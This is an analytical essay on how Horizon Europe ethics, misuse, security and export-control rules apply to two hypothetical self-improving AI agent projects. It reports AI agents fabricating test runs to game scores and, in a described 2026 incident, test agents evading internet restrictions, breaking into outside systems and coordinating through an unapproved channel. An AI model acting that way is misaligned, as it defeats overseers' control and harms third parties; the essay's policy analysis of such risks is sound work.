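For a self-improving agent, "human oversight" could mean control over the agent's development, so that a person can follow the changes, reject one or stop the run. It could also mean protection for people affected by the agent's decisions, such as a patient whose doctor can overrule a diagnostic program. The scaffold project needs the first kind of oversight and has almost no use for the second.

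The European Commission mainly has the second in mind. Its guide explains oversight as a way to uphold human autonomy, and says it is particularly relevant to systems that guide or influence people's decisions. A broader passage recommends developing AI in a way that allows for human oversight, traceability and auditability, and names three forms of oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. The guide doesn't define these terms, but they mean roughly, in order, that a person approves each decision, watches and can intervene, or decides whether to use the system at all. In the scaffold project, human-in-the-loop oversight would require approval of each rewrite, while human-on-the-loop oversight would only require someone to watch the run. However, the next sentence in the guide is about explaining decisions to users.

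Dainow and Brey come closer to the first meaning. They pair oversight with accountability rather than with autonomy, and their principle is that people should be able to "understand, supervise and control the design and operation" of AI systems. The word "design" covers the changes a self-improving agent makes to itself. However, the requirement that follows omits the word. Under that requirement, systems must allow for human control over their "decision cycles and operation" unless the team can give compelling reasons against it. Dainow and Brey return to design in their advice that audits should include the procedures and tools used in development.

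Even on the broad reading, the scaffold team could claim to comply. People wrote the loop, chose the tasks and can switch off the machine, so they indirectly supervise and control the design. It is less clear whether they *understand* it, and a strict expert would question them on that, but the expert would be relying on a voluntary document. A team that discussed oversight only in terms of users, and reported that it had no users, would probably comply with the text that beneficiaries must follow.

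The claim is much weaker for the training project. The team can stop the agent while it trains the successor, if somebody is watching, but the team cannot control how others operate the model after publication.

### The checklist answered for both projects

The table gives the answers that an honest and reasonably well-informed team would reach.

| Question | The scaffold project | The training project |
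|---|---|---|
| AI-based systems | Yes, unavoidably | Yes, unavoidably |
| Discrimination | No | Yes |
| Human decision-making | No is defensible | Yes |
| Social or environmental impact | No is defensible, less so if the team publishes the scaffold | Yes, unavoidably |
| Other ethical issues | Yes, if the team knows the published work | Yes |

The first yes answer requires four kinds of information, and the scaffold team has little to report for three of them. It has no participants to inform and hardly any data about people that could be biased, and repairing a Python library does not affect anyone's fundamental rights. The fourth is a detailed explanation of the potential ethics risks and the measures against them. Drift, gaming of the score and action outside the container all belong here, but the team has to identify these risks itself. The accompanying risk assessment must cover the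 development phase, which in this project is the whole experiment. The assessment is required only "if relevant", and under the trust-based approach it may stay in the team's own files.

The same question poses a different difficulty for the training team, which must explain how users will learn about the abilities and limitations of a successor model that doesn't exist yet. The team can honestly promise to test the model and publish the results with it.

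The scaffold team can safely answer no to the question on discrimination, because its agent makes no judgements about people. The training team can't answer no if the successor is a general language model, because the question is whether the system "could" "potentially" discriminate, and anyone who downloads the weights might use them to sort job applications. The usual remedy is to check the training data for bias, but in this project the agent chooses the data. The team would have to describe how it will check the agent's choices, so its answer to a question about fairness would also include some information about control of the training loop.

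The question about human decision-making has the most useful follow-up in the checklist. A team that answers yes must explain how humans will keep "meaningful control over the most important aspects" of the process. If the scaffold team explained this for its loop, the experts would learn who can reject a rewrite, on what grounds and how quickly. Read literally, the question calls for a yes from this team, because its agent makes decisions that programmers used to make. But the Commission's examples are decisions that affect life, health, well-being or rights, and economic, social or political decisions, and choosing a file editor is none of these. The team could therefore answer no in good faith, and the experts would get no explanation.

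The training team should answer yes, because people will consult the successor for all kinds of advice once it is public, and the agent may deal with people or services outside the project while it is online. The team might discuss only the future users in its answer. The question does not require the team to treat the successor's design as a decision that humans need to control, although the agent makes hundreds of design choices that no person reviews.

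The fourth question is harder for the scaffold team than it first appears, because the Commission's examples of social impact include the labour market and the agent's purpose is to do paid programmers' work better. The team could reply that a university prototype adds little to the effect of commercial coding agents, which is probably true while the scaffold stays in the laboratory. Publication weakens this argument, because others can then run the scaffold with a stronger model. The environmental half of the question is easier, since a run that costs a few thousand dollars in model fees can't use much electricity.

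The training project must answer yes to the question about "plausible alternative uses", because the team will give a capable model to anyone who wants it and some unintended uses are likely. The team must then justify the need for the technology, which no other line requires for Horizon Europe, and describe measures against harm after deployment. The plan's central weakness is that the team can't recall published weights, so all the effective measures come before release. A careful expert would notice that the answer contains little about preventing harm after deployment.

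### The catch-all question and risks that nobody can identify yet

The fifth question asks about any other ethical issues, such as subliminal, covert or deceptive AI, AI that stimulates addictive behaviour, and lifelike humanoid robots. The word "deceptive" could apply to the scaffold project, given that the Darwin Gödel Machine fabricated test runs. It is arguable whether such fabrication counts as deception in the Commission's sense, since the other examples concern effects on the public, and the fabrication misled only a scoring program and its authors. But the team needn't settle the definition, because the question covers *any* issue that the earlier ones miss. If the team knows about such behaviour and expects it to recur, the truthful answer is yes.

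A yes here has greater consequences than a yes to the first question, because the team must prepare a detailed risk assessment and mitigation plan, this time without the qualifier "if relevant". The strictest demand for documents therefore applies to hazards that the Commission did not name, and only to applicants who volunteer them. A team that has read the literature and is candid about it takes on more work than one that hasn't, which is a poor incentive. However, as head of the Commission's research ethics sector, Karatzas warned applicants in *Horizon Europe Research Ethics* that ethics panels tend to be averse to risk when a team is not ready, and advised them that an incomplete answer that acknowledges the issues is better than an empty one.

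The form's ninth heading, "other ethics issues", is a second catch-all, where applicants can specify the issues in up to 1,000 characters. The European Commission intends it for new developments that the standard questions don't fully cover, and its examples include man-machine interaction and the creation of androids and cyborgs. Self-modification would fit at least as well. When screening experts clear a proposal, they normally can't add comments to their report, but according to the Commission's slides for them, selecting the ninth heading opens a comment box. There they could at least record "the agent modifies its own code" as an ethics issue, which the team would then have to address.

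The instruction that follows the five questions suits self-improving agents better than any of the questions do. Applicants who cannot yet identify the risks of their AI system must describe the procedure by which they will detect, assess and address ethics issues, or explain why they need no such procedure. The Commission seems to have meant this for projects that are vague at the start. With a self-improving agent, uncertainty is part of the method and remains however well the team plans. The instruction allows for this because it lets applicants describe how they will find risks instead of listing them.

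A scaffold team could satisfy it with a short procedure. After every ten rounds, a person who did not write the loop runs a fixed set of tests that the agent has never seen. If the benchmark score has risen but the hidden test score has not, the run stops until someone has read the latest changes. The training team would need a longer procedure that lists the abilities to test in the successor, specifies a result for each that would rule out publication, and names someone with the authority to withhold the weights. Either procedure would bind the team that wrote it, as the rest of the self-assessment does.

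The instruction has two weaknesses. It appears only in the guide, and an applicant who believes the risks are already known can skip it. It also lets applicants explain why no procedure is needed instead of setting one up, which a confident team could easily do. "The agent runs in a sealed container" would be a plausible explanation, but it would leave drift and gaming of the score unexamined.

### How the answers compare with the Commission's serious cases

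Honest answers matter most if they help the experts to decide whether a proposal needs a full ethics assessment. Besides the general criteria, the European Commission gave its experts three AI examples of serious or complex issues in 2022:

- surveillance technology that is unnecessary or disproportionate in a democratic society;
- social scoring and automated profiling that could violate human dignity or lead to stigmatisation or discrimination;
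- systems that could have significant negative social or environmental impacts, through intended applications or plausible alternative uses.

Neither project watches, scores or profiles anyone. The third example is nearly the same as the fourth question of the checklist, with the word "significant" added. The training project probably meets it, because its team has already had to answer yes to that question and will find it hard to show that an unrestricted release must have a small impact. The scaffold project probably doesn't, even if its team mentions the labour market. An expert could still send the scaffold project to assessment under the general criteria, since these are only examples, but none of the AI examples resembles an agent rewriting itself.

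The European Commission's guide also lists AI systems that may be "inherently problematic", including those that deceive or manipulate people, reduce people's power over their own lives, or cause physical, psychological or financial harm. All of these are effects on people. The guide gives "AI applications involving human-machine cooperation" as an example of a significant or complex issue for which a project should appoint an ethics adviser. Taken literally, this would treat an agent that works alongside a programmer as more serious than an agent that works alone for two weeks.

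More recent briefings still emphasise discrimination. The AI part of Fernandez-Ranada's March 2026 presentation covers the checklist's question on stigmatisation and discrimination, and illustrates ethics by design with checks for biased algorithms and accessible interfaces. A further slide headed "Artificial intelligence" reads "Coming up", as it did in the June 2025 version. Discrimination deserves the attention because it is a common and well-documented harm, and far more applicants build classifiers than self-improving agents. But an applicant or expert who learned about the AI item from such a briefing would have no reason to ask about a self-improvement loop.

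### Who judges whether the system is robust

Until 2025, scientific evaluators also had to look at the AI in a proposal. Early in the programme, they had to state whether a project used or developed AI and, if it did, assess its technical robustness as part of the score for excellence. Technical robustness covers resilience to attack, a fallback plan, general safety, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. According to Karatzas, the ethics experts then took this assessment into account.

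That arrangement suited the scaffold project well. An evaluator chosen for expertise in AI could judge how strong the container is (resilience and general safety), what happens when a version misbehaves (the fallback plan), and whether a second run would produce a similar agent (reproducibility). Ethics experts without that background could rely on the result.

*Horizon Europe Proposal Evaluation* (2025), the European Commission's standard briefing for evaluators, states that from the 2025 work programme onwards, applicants no longer have to demonstrate the robustness of their AI tools unless the topic's conditions require it. Evaluators assess robustness only where the topic's description or conditions specify this. In relevant topics, they still record whether a project involves AI, and the Commission uses the answer for what it calls "proper follow-up". Evaluators needn't comment on ethics,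 because successful proposals will have a separate ethics review.

The Commission presents the change as a simplification, and it is sensible for most applicants. A historian who uses a commercial program to transcribe letters gains nothing by writing a page on the program's resilience to attack. But the change now also exempts teams that build AI agents, for whom the assessment was useful.

Applicants must still address AI elsewhere in the proposal. *PF* (2025), a blog post on the Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, explains that they should describe it under excellence as they would any other key method, without addressing robustness. They must also answer yes to the AI question on the form and discuss the ethics in the self-assessment. An evaluator could therefore criticise weak containment of an agent as a flaw in the method, but is no longer specifically required to look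 for it.

The guide doesn't reflect this change either. It still requires applicants to demonstrate technical robustness and safety in the ethics self-assessment, although the scientific part no longer does. Unless a topic specifies a robustness check, the ethics experts now have to judge the container without a specialist's assessment. The Commission could restore that assessment by writing it into a topic on AI agents. It can't easily do so for the postdoctoral fellowships, where applicants choose their own subjects and could propose a project on self-improving agents that no topic covers.

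## Potential misuse of results

Under its AI heading, the European Commission's guide mostly covers how a system will affect people. Section 10 deals separately with misuse, and applies to any project that starts with or creates materials, methods, technologies or knowledge that could be "misused for unethical purposes". A scaffold and a set of model weights are both technologies, so both test projects produce something that could be misused. The section doesn't cover research misconduct, such as fabricated evidence.

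The guide suggests two questions for identifying misuse:

- *The harm question.* Could the materials, methods, technologies or knowledge harm humans, animals or the environment if "modified or enhanced"?
- *The purpose question.* Could they serve purposes other than the intended ones, and would such use be unethical?

Applicants who see a risk must assess it, explain how they will prevent misuse and give details of the relevant laws. Suggested measures include giving staff safety training, changing the project's design (for example, by using dummy data), publishing only part of the results, and appointing an independent ethics adviser.

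The European Commission's separate guidance note, *Potential misuse of research* (2021), has a longer list of questions, including what would happen if the results "ended up in the wrong hands". It also tells applicants to consider risks that will outlast the project, which is good advice for anyone who plans to publish model weights. The note is stricter on AI than the guide, since it says every project that develops or uses AI "must" adopt ethics by design. But it then refers readers to Dainow and Brey's guidelines, which describe the method as voluntary.

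Misuse was once more prominent on the ethics form. In a note for Horizon 2020, the European Commission told applicants to tick a misuse box in the ethics table and warned that evaluators might lower a proposal's mark if it handled the issue badly. The current ethics issues table has no such box, as shown in the European Commission's *Standard Application Form (HE EIC TRANSITION)* (2024), a sample form for one of Horizon Europe's innovation schemes. The ethics section mentions misuse only in the self-assessment instructions, as one example of a project's possible impact. Applicants must answer a yes-or-no question about misuse in the next part of the form, the security issues table.

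### Which misuse goes to the security appraisal

The Commission's security appraisal covers results that could serve crime or terrorism, or lead to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Applicants must report any other potential misuse in the ethics issues table, under whichever heading fits. Fernandez-Ranada gives the example of surveillance technology that could curtail civil liberties. For a self-improving agent, the heading would be "artificial intelligence" or "other ethics issues".

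In the security issues table, the European Commission first asks whether the activity has "the potential for misuse of results". Applicants who answer yes must then say whether it provides knowledge, materials or technologies "that could be channelled into crime and/or terrorism", and whether it could result in one of those weapons. They have 5,000 characters to describe their precautions. The first question is broader than the other two, so a team worried about some other misuse could answer yes to the first and no to the others. Most applicants will probably read the follow-up questions as a definition of misuse and answer no to all three.

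Under Horizon 2020, officials checked the security of proposals only in topics that the Commission had flagged as sensitive, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Security Scrutiny*. Every Horizon Europe applicant completes the table, but most proposals go no further. Chondrogianni (2021), in *Security Appraisal Procedure*, describes three stages of review for proposals that are in line for funding:

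1. *Pre-screening.* The funding body's staff examine a proposal if the applicant answered yes to a security question, or if they have noticed an issue themselves.
2. *Screening.* Staff in the Commission's home affairs department review the result and decide whether the proposal needs scrutiny.
3. *Scrutiny.* National security experts examine proposals that the screening found very likely to raise issues in need of mitigation.

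Proposals in flagged topics go directly to scrutiny. Misiak (2026) notes in *Security Appraisal* that most topics in the programme's civil security cluster are flagged. A university team that builds coding agents would more likely apply elsewhere, where review depends on the team's own answers or on an alert official.

According to Martínez-Garcia, in *Security Scrutiny and Classified Information in Horizon Europe proposals*, the scrutiny group has 58 experts, who usually work for a ministry or a national security authority. They can clear a proposal, attach conditions or find it too sensitive to fund. All conditions become contractual obligations. They might restrict who receives a document, classify it, adjust the scope of part of the project, or require a security officer, an advisory board or staff training.

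Unlike an ethics panel, the experts can refuse a proposal in a single review. But they refuse on grounds of secrecy, either because the information is too sensitive or because the applicants aren't equipped to handle classified material. The European Commission's *Security Appraisal Procedure* (2025) limits the scrutiny to protecting classified information, with "no ethics assessment, no dual-use". In slides from March 2026, however, Misiak says the scrutiny's purpose is to address misuse of results for crime or terrorism.

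The two descriptions agree if misuse begins when the wrong person reads a document. In one of the guidance note's examples, researchers look for weaknesses in airport security, and a leak of their findings would help an attacker. Restricting access to the report removes most of that danger. It would do much less to prevent harm that an agent causes while the experiment is still running, before anyone outside the team has received anything.

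### Three routes to harm

A self-improving agent could cause harm in at least three ways, and each needs different precautions.

Someone could download the published scaffold, connect it to a stronger model and use it to break into other people's computers. The team can reduce this risk by limiting what it publishes and who receives it.

*The experiment causes an accident.* An agent's faulty rewrite of its own code fills a shared disk and destroys another group's data. The harm is unintended and results from the agent doing its job badly. Backups, time limits and ordinary care would help.

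*The agent acts outside its task.* It does something no one asked for because this seems to help it reach its goal. The agent may be working very well, so making it more reliable at reaching the goal could make the problem worse. The team needs a container that a capable agent can't escape, and people to monitor the agent.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the clearest published example of the third route. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several of its models, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Agents built on these models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's, where they obtained some private data. OpenAI calls these "dangerous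 actions that no human directed".

Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass the test, and that OpenAI said they had no malicious intent. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own report concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The attack did not improve the scores, because the agents were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

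Extracts that OpenAI published from the agents' written reasoning suggest that the agents had some awareness of what they were doing. In one, an agent noted that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorised, then went on to consider the goal. But no person intended the harm, and funders' rules about misuse are normally written for cases where someone did.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give a second account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They describe a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated through a message board that nobody had approved. Their investigation was separate from OpenAI's, but it was short and took place at OpenAI's own premises, where they spent a total of six days.

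"Accident" is an incomplete description of the incident, because the agents adapted in a way that faulty equipment doesn't. OpenAI's staff rebuilt an affected system in early July, and within days the agents had found new ways around the restrictions. Better security might have prevented the attack, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warning signs. But CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend) had failed as much as security had.

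The incident is relevant because a self-improvement loop also rewards high scores. It isn't an example of self-improvement going wrong, since none of the published accounts describes these agents as rewriting their own code. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training then reinforced it. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring versions could also reinforce cheating, unless somebody checks how each version earned its score.

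### Whether accidents and the agent's own actions count as misuse

Read strictly, the definition covers only the first route, because a technology is "misused for unethical purposes" only when someone has such a purpose, and no one does in the other two cases.

The Commission's material doesn't keep to the strict reading, at least for accidents. One example of potential misuse in the guidance note is a laboratory that reconstructs an extinct virus. The Commission points out that the virus's release, "whether accidentally or on purpose", could cause millions of deaths. Both documents also suggest safety training, which makes more sense as a precaution against accidents than against theft. The ethics issues table has another place for accidents, under environment, health and safety, where applicants must report any "substances or processes" that may harm people. A training run could count as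 a process, but few computer scientists would think of it as one.

The argument for including the third route is that the harm question requires no user or bad purpose. It concerns only whether a technology could do harm if modified or enhanced, and it doesn't specify who modifies it. An agent that enhances itself and then breaks into a company's systems fits this description reasonably well. It fits the guidance note's version even better, because that covers harm that technologies could do "by themselves or if modified or enhanced". By "by themselves" the Commission probably meant "in their present form", but the words also describe an agent that acts without a user.

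One objection to this reading is that the harm question in the guide concerns humans, animals and the environment, whereas the agents in July harmed computer systems and the company that ran them. The agents may have obtained data about people, but an applicant could reasonably say that a break-in harms no one physically. The guidance note partly resolves this by including harm "in any other way" and effects on the security of individuals, groups or states. However, the clause in every ethics summary report binds beneficiaries to the guide, and a team that relied on the guide alone could take the narrower view.

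The guide covers technologies that a project "involved or generated", and the agent running in the experiment is involved from the first day. This makes the other objection weaker, which is that the Commission's heading refers to misuse of *results* and the attack happened during a test, before there were any results to misuse.

The purpose question is less useful here. At least at the outset, OpenAI's agents were trying to pass the test they had been given, but the means they chose were wrong. An applicant who considered only what purposes an agent might serve could truthfully answer that it serves just one, solving benchmark tasks, and miss the hazard.

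So the Commission's idea of misuse fairly clearly covers accidents, but it covers an agent's own actions only if read generously. A team can still report the third route in the ethics issues table, where any issue that the security table does not cover belongs. But the team would have to think of the issue without being prompted, as it would with the AI checklist.

### How the two questions apply to the test projects

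| Question | The scaffold project | The training project |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, read literally | Yes, because modification is the method | Yes |
| Harm, read in the light of the examples | Probably no | Probably yes |
| Purpose | Yes if the team publishes the scaffold | Yes |

The choice of reading makes little difference for the training project. People could use a published language model to harass others or to profile a minority, and the guide lists profiling among the activities most vulnerable to misuse. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further, so it will probably be "modified or enhanced" soon after release.

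The scaffold project's answer depends on which reading the team uses. On the literal reading, the team can hardly call modification remote or hypothetical, because it intends to modify and enhance its agent dozens of times and measures success by how much the agent improves. It should therefore answer yes if a more capable version could do harm.

The literal reading seems too broad, because almost any program, even a text editor, could do harm with enough modification. The Commission can't have wanted every software project to answer yes. The experts would learn nothing from the answer, and a university would have to write risk assessments for its timetable software.

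The examples suggest a narrower reading. Besides the virus and the airports, the Commission mentions surveillance and profiling, and it recommends further reading on biological risk. The phrase "released, modified or enhanced", which appears in both documents, sounds like it describes work on dangerous microbes. Someone who starts from these cases will look for something already hazardous, or nearly so, and ask whether the project could make it worse. An agent that repairs Python libraries in a sealed container doesn't look like that, so the team would answer no.

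The literal reading is more reasonable if it covers only modifications that the applicant can *foresee*. Article 19 of the Horizon Europe regulation gives this limit some legal support, because it requires a self-assessment of foreseeable ethics issues. The reading would then exclude the text editor, which would become dangerous only if somebody rebuilt it for that purpose. It would still cover the scaffold project's own rewrites and the likely next step after publication, putting a newer model into the scaffold, as Zhang and colleagues did with theirs.

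On that reading, the scaffold team should answer yes to the harm question and then explain why the risk is small, if it is. This seems the better interpretation because the guide presents its examples as activities that "could" be vulnerable and ends with a general category. I doubt most applicants would reach it without help. A team in a hurry would see that none of the specific examples matched its work and move on.

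The question about purpose is easier to answer. An agent that can repair programs can also help to write malicious ones, an unethical use that the team doesn't intend. Outsiders have little opportunity to use the agent this way if the team keeps the scaffold in the laboratory, but the answer should be yes if the team publishes the code.

Some of the guide's precautions transfer well to these projects. Where the guide suggests dummy data, the training project could use a stored copy of selected web pages, so that the agent can learn without live internet access. The scaffold team could publish its method, its scores and the history of its failures but withhold the best version. However, other researchers could not then check the main result directly, and the programme generally aims for results to be shared.

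### Whether skill at writing code raises a security issue

The security question about crime is also very broad if read literally. Criminals use ordinary software, so nearly any useful program "could be channelled" into crime. Officials must therefore mean something narrower, and Martínez-Garcia's list of sensitive subjects, which includes explosives, border security, organised crime and digital security, suggests what they mean. The sensitive types of result include assessments of vulnerabilities and of capabilities.

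The scaffold project's benchmark consists of software repair jobs, so the project is not research on digital security. But repairing software is closely related to attacking it, since someone who can find and fix a fault in a program is partway to exploiting one. By rewarding skill at repair, the loop could also make an agent better at breaking into systems, even if no one intended this.

The answer depends on how much the project adds to what a criminal can already get. The scaffold team uses an existing model that others can get without the scaffold. "No" is a fair answer if the improved scaffold makes the model only slightly better at attacking systems, but if it makes the model much better, the scaffold belongs in the security table, whatever the team set out to do. The team can't tell which is true from results on repair tasks, and the improved scaffold doesn't exist at the time of the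 application.

The team could find out during the project by running the first and last versions of the agent on a set of security exercises. This would be a smaller version of the kind of test OpenAI was conducting in July, so the team would have to run it in a container with no route to the internet. A promise to run the test would still be more informative than a guess in either direction.

It is hard to justify answering "no" for the training project if the successor model will be good at code. OpenAI warns that models can now find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems, and expects many models outside the company, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A university's successor model may fall well short of that, but the applicant can't know in advance. The question about weapons is less likely to apply to either project, although the training team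 would need to test a general model before ruling it out.

Answering yes brings extra work and possibly a delay, so applicants have a reason to read the question narrowly. If they answer no, the funding body's staff can still start a pre-screening, but only if they recognise that a project about software repair might raise a security issue. The scrutiny may not supply the missing technical judgement, since Chondrogianni stresses that it is not a technical re-evaluation of the proposal.

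Even so, the security appraisal has one tool that would suit the training project very well. The European Commission's *Information on Security Issues (Security Section)* (2022) allows a team to list a deliverable as sensitive, which in principle restricts access to the consortium, the funding body and named recipients who need it. The team can change the list during the project only with the funder's prior written approval. If the successor's weights were listed from the start, the team would have to test the model and ask permission before publishing it. This depends on the agreement naming the weights as a deliverable, and on somebody having treated the project as a security matter before the grant was signed.

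## Dual use and the rule that research must be civil

The security appraisal looks for results that could help criminals or terrorists. Armed forces might also want a project's results, and people usually call technology that suits both soldiers and civilians "dual use". Funders, researchers and export officials use that term for three different things:

- *Dual-use items* are goods, software and technology that export control law lists because they have both civil and military uses. The EU's list is Annex I of Regulation 2021/821, and the UK keeps its own. An item is on the list if it fits a technical description there, whatever its owner intends.
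- *Dual-use research of concern* is research whose results someone could directly misapply to do grave harm. The term comes from the life sciences, where the standard example is an experiment that makes a virus spread more easily. The severity of the harm matters here, and the culprit need not be a soldier.
- *The civil-only rule* is Horizon Europe's requirement that research have an "exclusive focus on civil applications". It depends on the purpose of the research.

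A project can fall under one of these and not the others. A university that builds a high-precision machine tool to make dental implants may be working with a listed item, but for a civil purpose. A study of how soldiers sleep has a military purpose but probably involves no listed items.

### From a question to a declaration

The Horizon 2020 ethics table included one question on whether the research involved dual-use items and another on whether it could raise concerns about the civil focus. Neither question appears in the European Commission's *Standard Proposal Template (RIA, IA)* (2021), which contains both the ethics issues table and the security issues table for Horizon Europe. Instead, the coordinator must make a declaration on the first pages of the proposal.

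In the European Commission's *Standard Application Form (EIT)* (2022), applicants declare that their proposal focuses exclusively on civil applications. They also confirm that if the project involves dual-use items, as defined in Regulation 2021/821, they will follow the rules, for example by obtaining export licences before using them. A false statement can lead to administrative sanctions.

Because of the "if", a team can sign the declaration without saying, or even finding out, whether its project involves such items. Under Horizon 2020, a team that answered yes gave the ethics experts information to review, whereas now they receive only a promise to obey a law that already binds the team. The declaration passes the coverage test because every applicant must sign it, but it hardly passes the test of asking applicants about the hazard.

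In one question of the ethics issues table, under the heading for non-EU countries, the European Commission comes close to export control by asking whether the team plans to export from the EU any material other than data. The neighbouring question lists tissue samples, live animals and historical objects as examples of local resources, so a team sending code to a partner in Bristol would probably not count it as material.

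Official and university advice appears to differ on where dual use now belongs. In *Research ethics in Horizon Europe*, the Technical University of Denmark tells its researchers that the security issues table covers dual use, but the European Commission's slides of November 2025 exclude it from the security scrutiny.

The two statements concern different steps and probably use "dual use" in different senses. DTU defines it as civil technology that people can use for a military purpose or misuse for crime or terrorism, and the second part of that definition matches the misuse questions in the table. The slide describes only the later scrutiny by national security experts. So DTU is right about crime and terrorism, but the table has no question about ordinary military use. An applicant could mention military use under "other security issues", in up to 1,000 characters, but otherwise it appears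 only in the declaration.

### What makes research civil

Article 7(1) of the regulation that established Horizon Europe requires the research it funds to focus exclusively on civil applications. According to the European Commission's *Research with an exclusive focus on civil applications* (2024), Horizon Europe can't fund research intended for a military application. Defence companies and military organisations may take part in a project, but only in exclusively civil activities. The EU funds defence research through a separate programme, the European Defence Fund.

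The same note states that many technologies are generic and meet the needs of both civil and military users. The declaration also implies this, because its second part would be pointless if a civil project could never involve a dual-use item. The rule therefore excludes military aims but allows technology that armies could also use.

The scaffold project easily meets the rule that research must be civil, because its agent repairs open-source software and the team wants to know whether an agent can improve itself. The research is still civil even though armed forces also need software repaired.

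The training project can comply too, provided the team has a civil purpose for the successor. Any army could download the published weights, but the rule concerns the focus of the funded activities, so later military use by others would not by itself breach it. A licence that forbids military use might show good faith, though the team would have little hope of enforcing it against a foreign defence ministry.

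The declaration describes the proposal, but the European Commission's model grant agreement also requires beneficiaries to *ensure* that their activities keep an exclusive civil focus after signature. For most projects this adds little, since a team knows when it has taken on military work. In the training project, however, the agent chooses the data and tests for its successor. It might select a public set of aerial photographs labelled for military targets because training on them raised an image recognition score. The team's purpose would still be civil, and one such dataset would hardly change the project's focus. But a team that never checked the agent's choices could not claim to have ensured that the project stayed civil.

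A defence partner could change whether the scaffold project counts as exclusively civil, even if its code and method stayed the same. If an arms manufacturer joined and offered its own repair jobs as the benchmark, the loop would keep whichever versions were best at maintaining weapons software, and the project would no longer be exclusively civil.

Scientific evaluators also check the declaration by recording whether a proposal keeps to civil applications. They can judge this from the stated objectives and the list of partners, without understanding the self-improvement loop. However, a finding that the purpose is civil does not show whether the agent games its score or can leave its container.

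The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* (2026) also uses the civil mandate as a reason to exclude partners. The Commission bars Chinese universities under the country's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology from all projects under the main work programme, citing both the mandate and China's strategy of fusing civil and military research. It also bars other Chinese organisations from most of the programme's collaborative research, with exceptions in fields such as climate science and biodiversity. These restrictions limit who may join either test project's consortium, but not who may download what it publishes.

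### How export control treats software and weights

Regulation 2021/821 applies to exporters whether or not they have a grant. It requires a licence to export a listed item from the EU, and exporting includes sending software or technology electronically, such as in an email to a colleague in Boston, or making it available online to people outside the EU.

The regulation clearly covers software, which it defines as programs. Model weights are harder to classify because they are numbers that a program reads. They might instead count as technology, which the regulation defines as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The classification matters only if an entry on the list covers the model.

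Annex I has no entry for AI agents, language models in general or self-modifying software. The Commission's 2025 revision added entries for quantum computers and equipment for making advanced chips, but none for these kinds of software. The list does include "neural computers", but these are hardware built to imitate neurons, so ordinary chips running a neural network don't qualify.

The nearest entries concern intrusion software, which evades a computer's defences to extract data or change how its programs run. Annex I lists software "specially designed or modified" to generate, control or deliver it. The scaffold project's agent would not fit, even if it also became better at attacking programs, because the team designed it to repair them. If the loop instead rewarded successful break-ins, its best version after 80 rounds might well be specially modified to generate intrusion software.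 It should make no difference that no person wrote the modifications, because the entry describes the item rather than its author, but I know of no case that has tested this.

Unlisted items can also need a licence because of their destination. An exporter must apply for a licence if the authorities say that an item may contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or to military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who already knows of such a use must notify the authorities. These rules could stop the scaffold team from sending its code to a particular foreign laboratory, but they work much less well for a public release, which has no particular recipient.

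Two exemptions protect most academic work on listed technology:

- *Public domain.* The controls don't apply to software or technology that is already available without restrictions on its further dissemination. Ordinary copyright doesn't count as a restriction.
- *Basic scientific research.* The controls don't apply to technology from work undertaken mainly to learn about fundamental principles, and not primarily directed towards a practical aim.

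A Dutch dispute tested the limits of both in 2012. Officials required Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, to obtain an export licence before he published how he had made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. His institution obtained the licence but challenged the requirement in court. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, partly because it thought the work had a practical aim. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, which left open whether a scientist needs a licence to publish.

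If the Dutch court is right about basic research, the scaffold team could not count on that exemption, because building a better coding agent is a practical aim. But the team doesn't need it as long as its agent matches no entry on the list. The same is true of the training team, unless it trains the successor specifically for something listed.

If a future control list included some AI models, the public domain exemption would create more paperwork for teams that released their weights cautiously, because it depends on how widely information is available, not on how dangerous it is. Once a team had put its weights online for everyone, further copies would be free of control. A team that gave its weights only to vetted researchers, who had to promise not to pass them on, would still need licences for the foreign ones.

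### The funder's own controls on transfer

The European Commission's model agreement has a provision similar to an export control. If the call conditions allow it, the funder can object when a beneficiary wants to transfer ownership of results, or grant an exclusive licence, to an organisation in a country outside the programme. The beneficiary must give notice and assess the likely effect on EU interests, including ethics and security. The funder then has 60 days to object, and the transfer can't go ahead in the meantime. The right to object lasts for up to four years after the project ends.

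This is one of the stronger powers in the agreement, but it doesn't cover the training project's planned release, because publishing weights under an open licence transfers no ownership and is not exclusive. The funder could therefore block the sale of the successor to an American company, but could not use this clause to stop the team from publishing its weights.

A beneficiary in a consortium must normally give its partners at least 15 days' notice before it disseminates results, and they can object if publication would significantly harm their legitimate interests. A cautious partner in the training project could use the notice period to ask for further tests. But the clause protects the partners' interests rather than the public's, and a university working alone has no partners to notify.

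The duty to disseminate results is also subject to security rules and legitimate interests, and it does not require a team to publish every version. Under the agreement, research data should be as open as possible and as closed as necessary. A team that withheld its weights for safety would have to explain why, but it would have a reasonable argument.

### The UK counterparts

British export law closely resembles the EU's because the UK kept the EU's earlier regulation after Brexit, though it has since amended it. The Export Control Joint Unit, part of the Department for Business and Trade, issues the licences. The exemptions for the public domain and basic research also apply in Britain. Like the EU list, the UK list has no entry for self-improving agents as such, so the result for both test projects is the same as under EU law. In a joint Horizon Europe project, each partner follows the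 law of the country it exports from.

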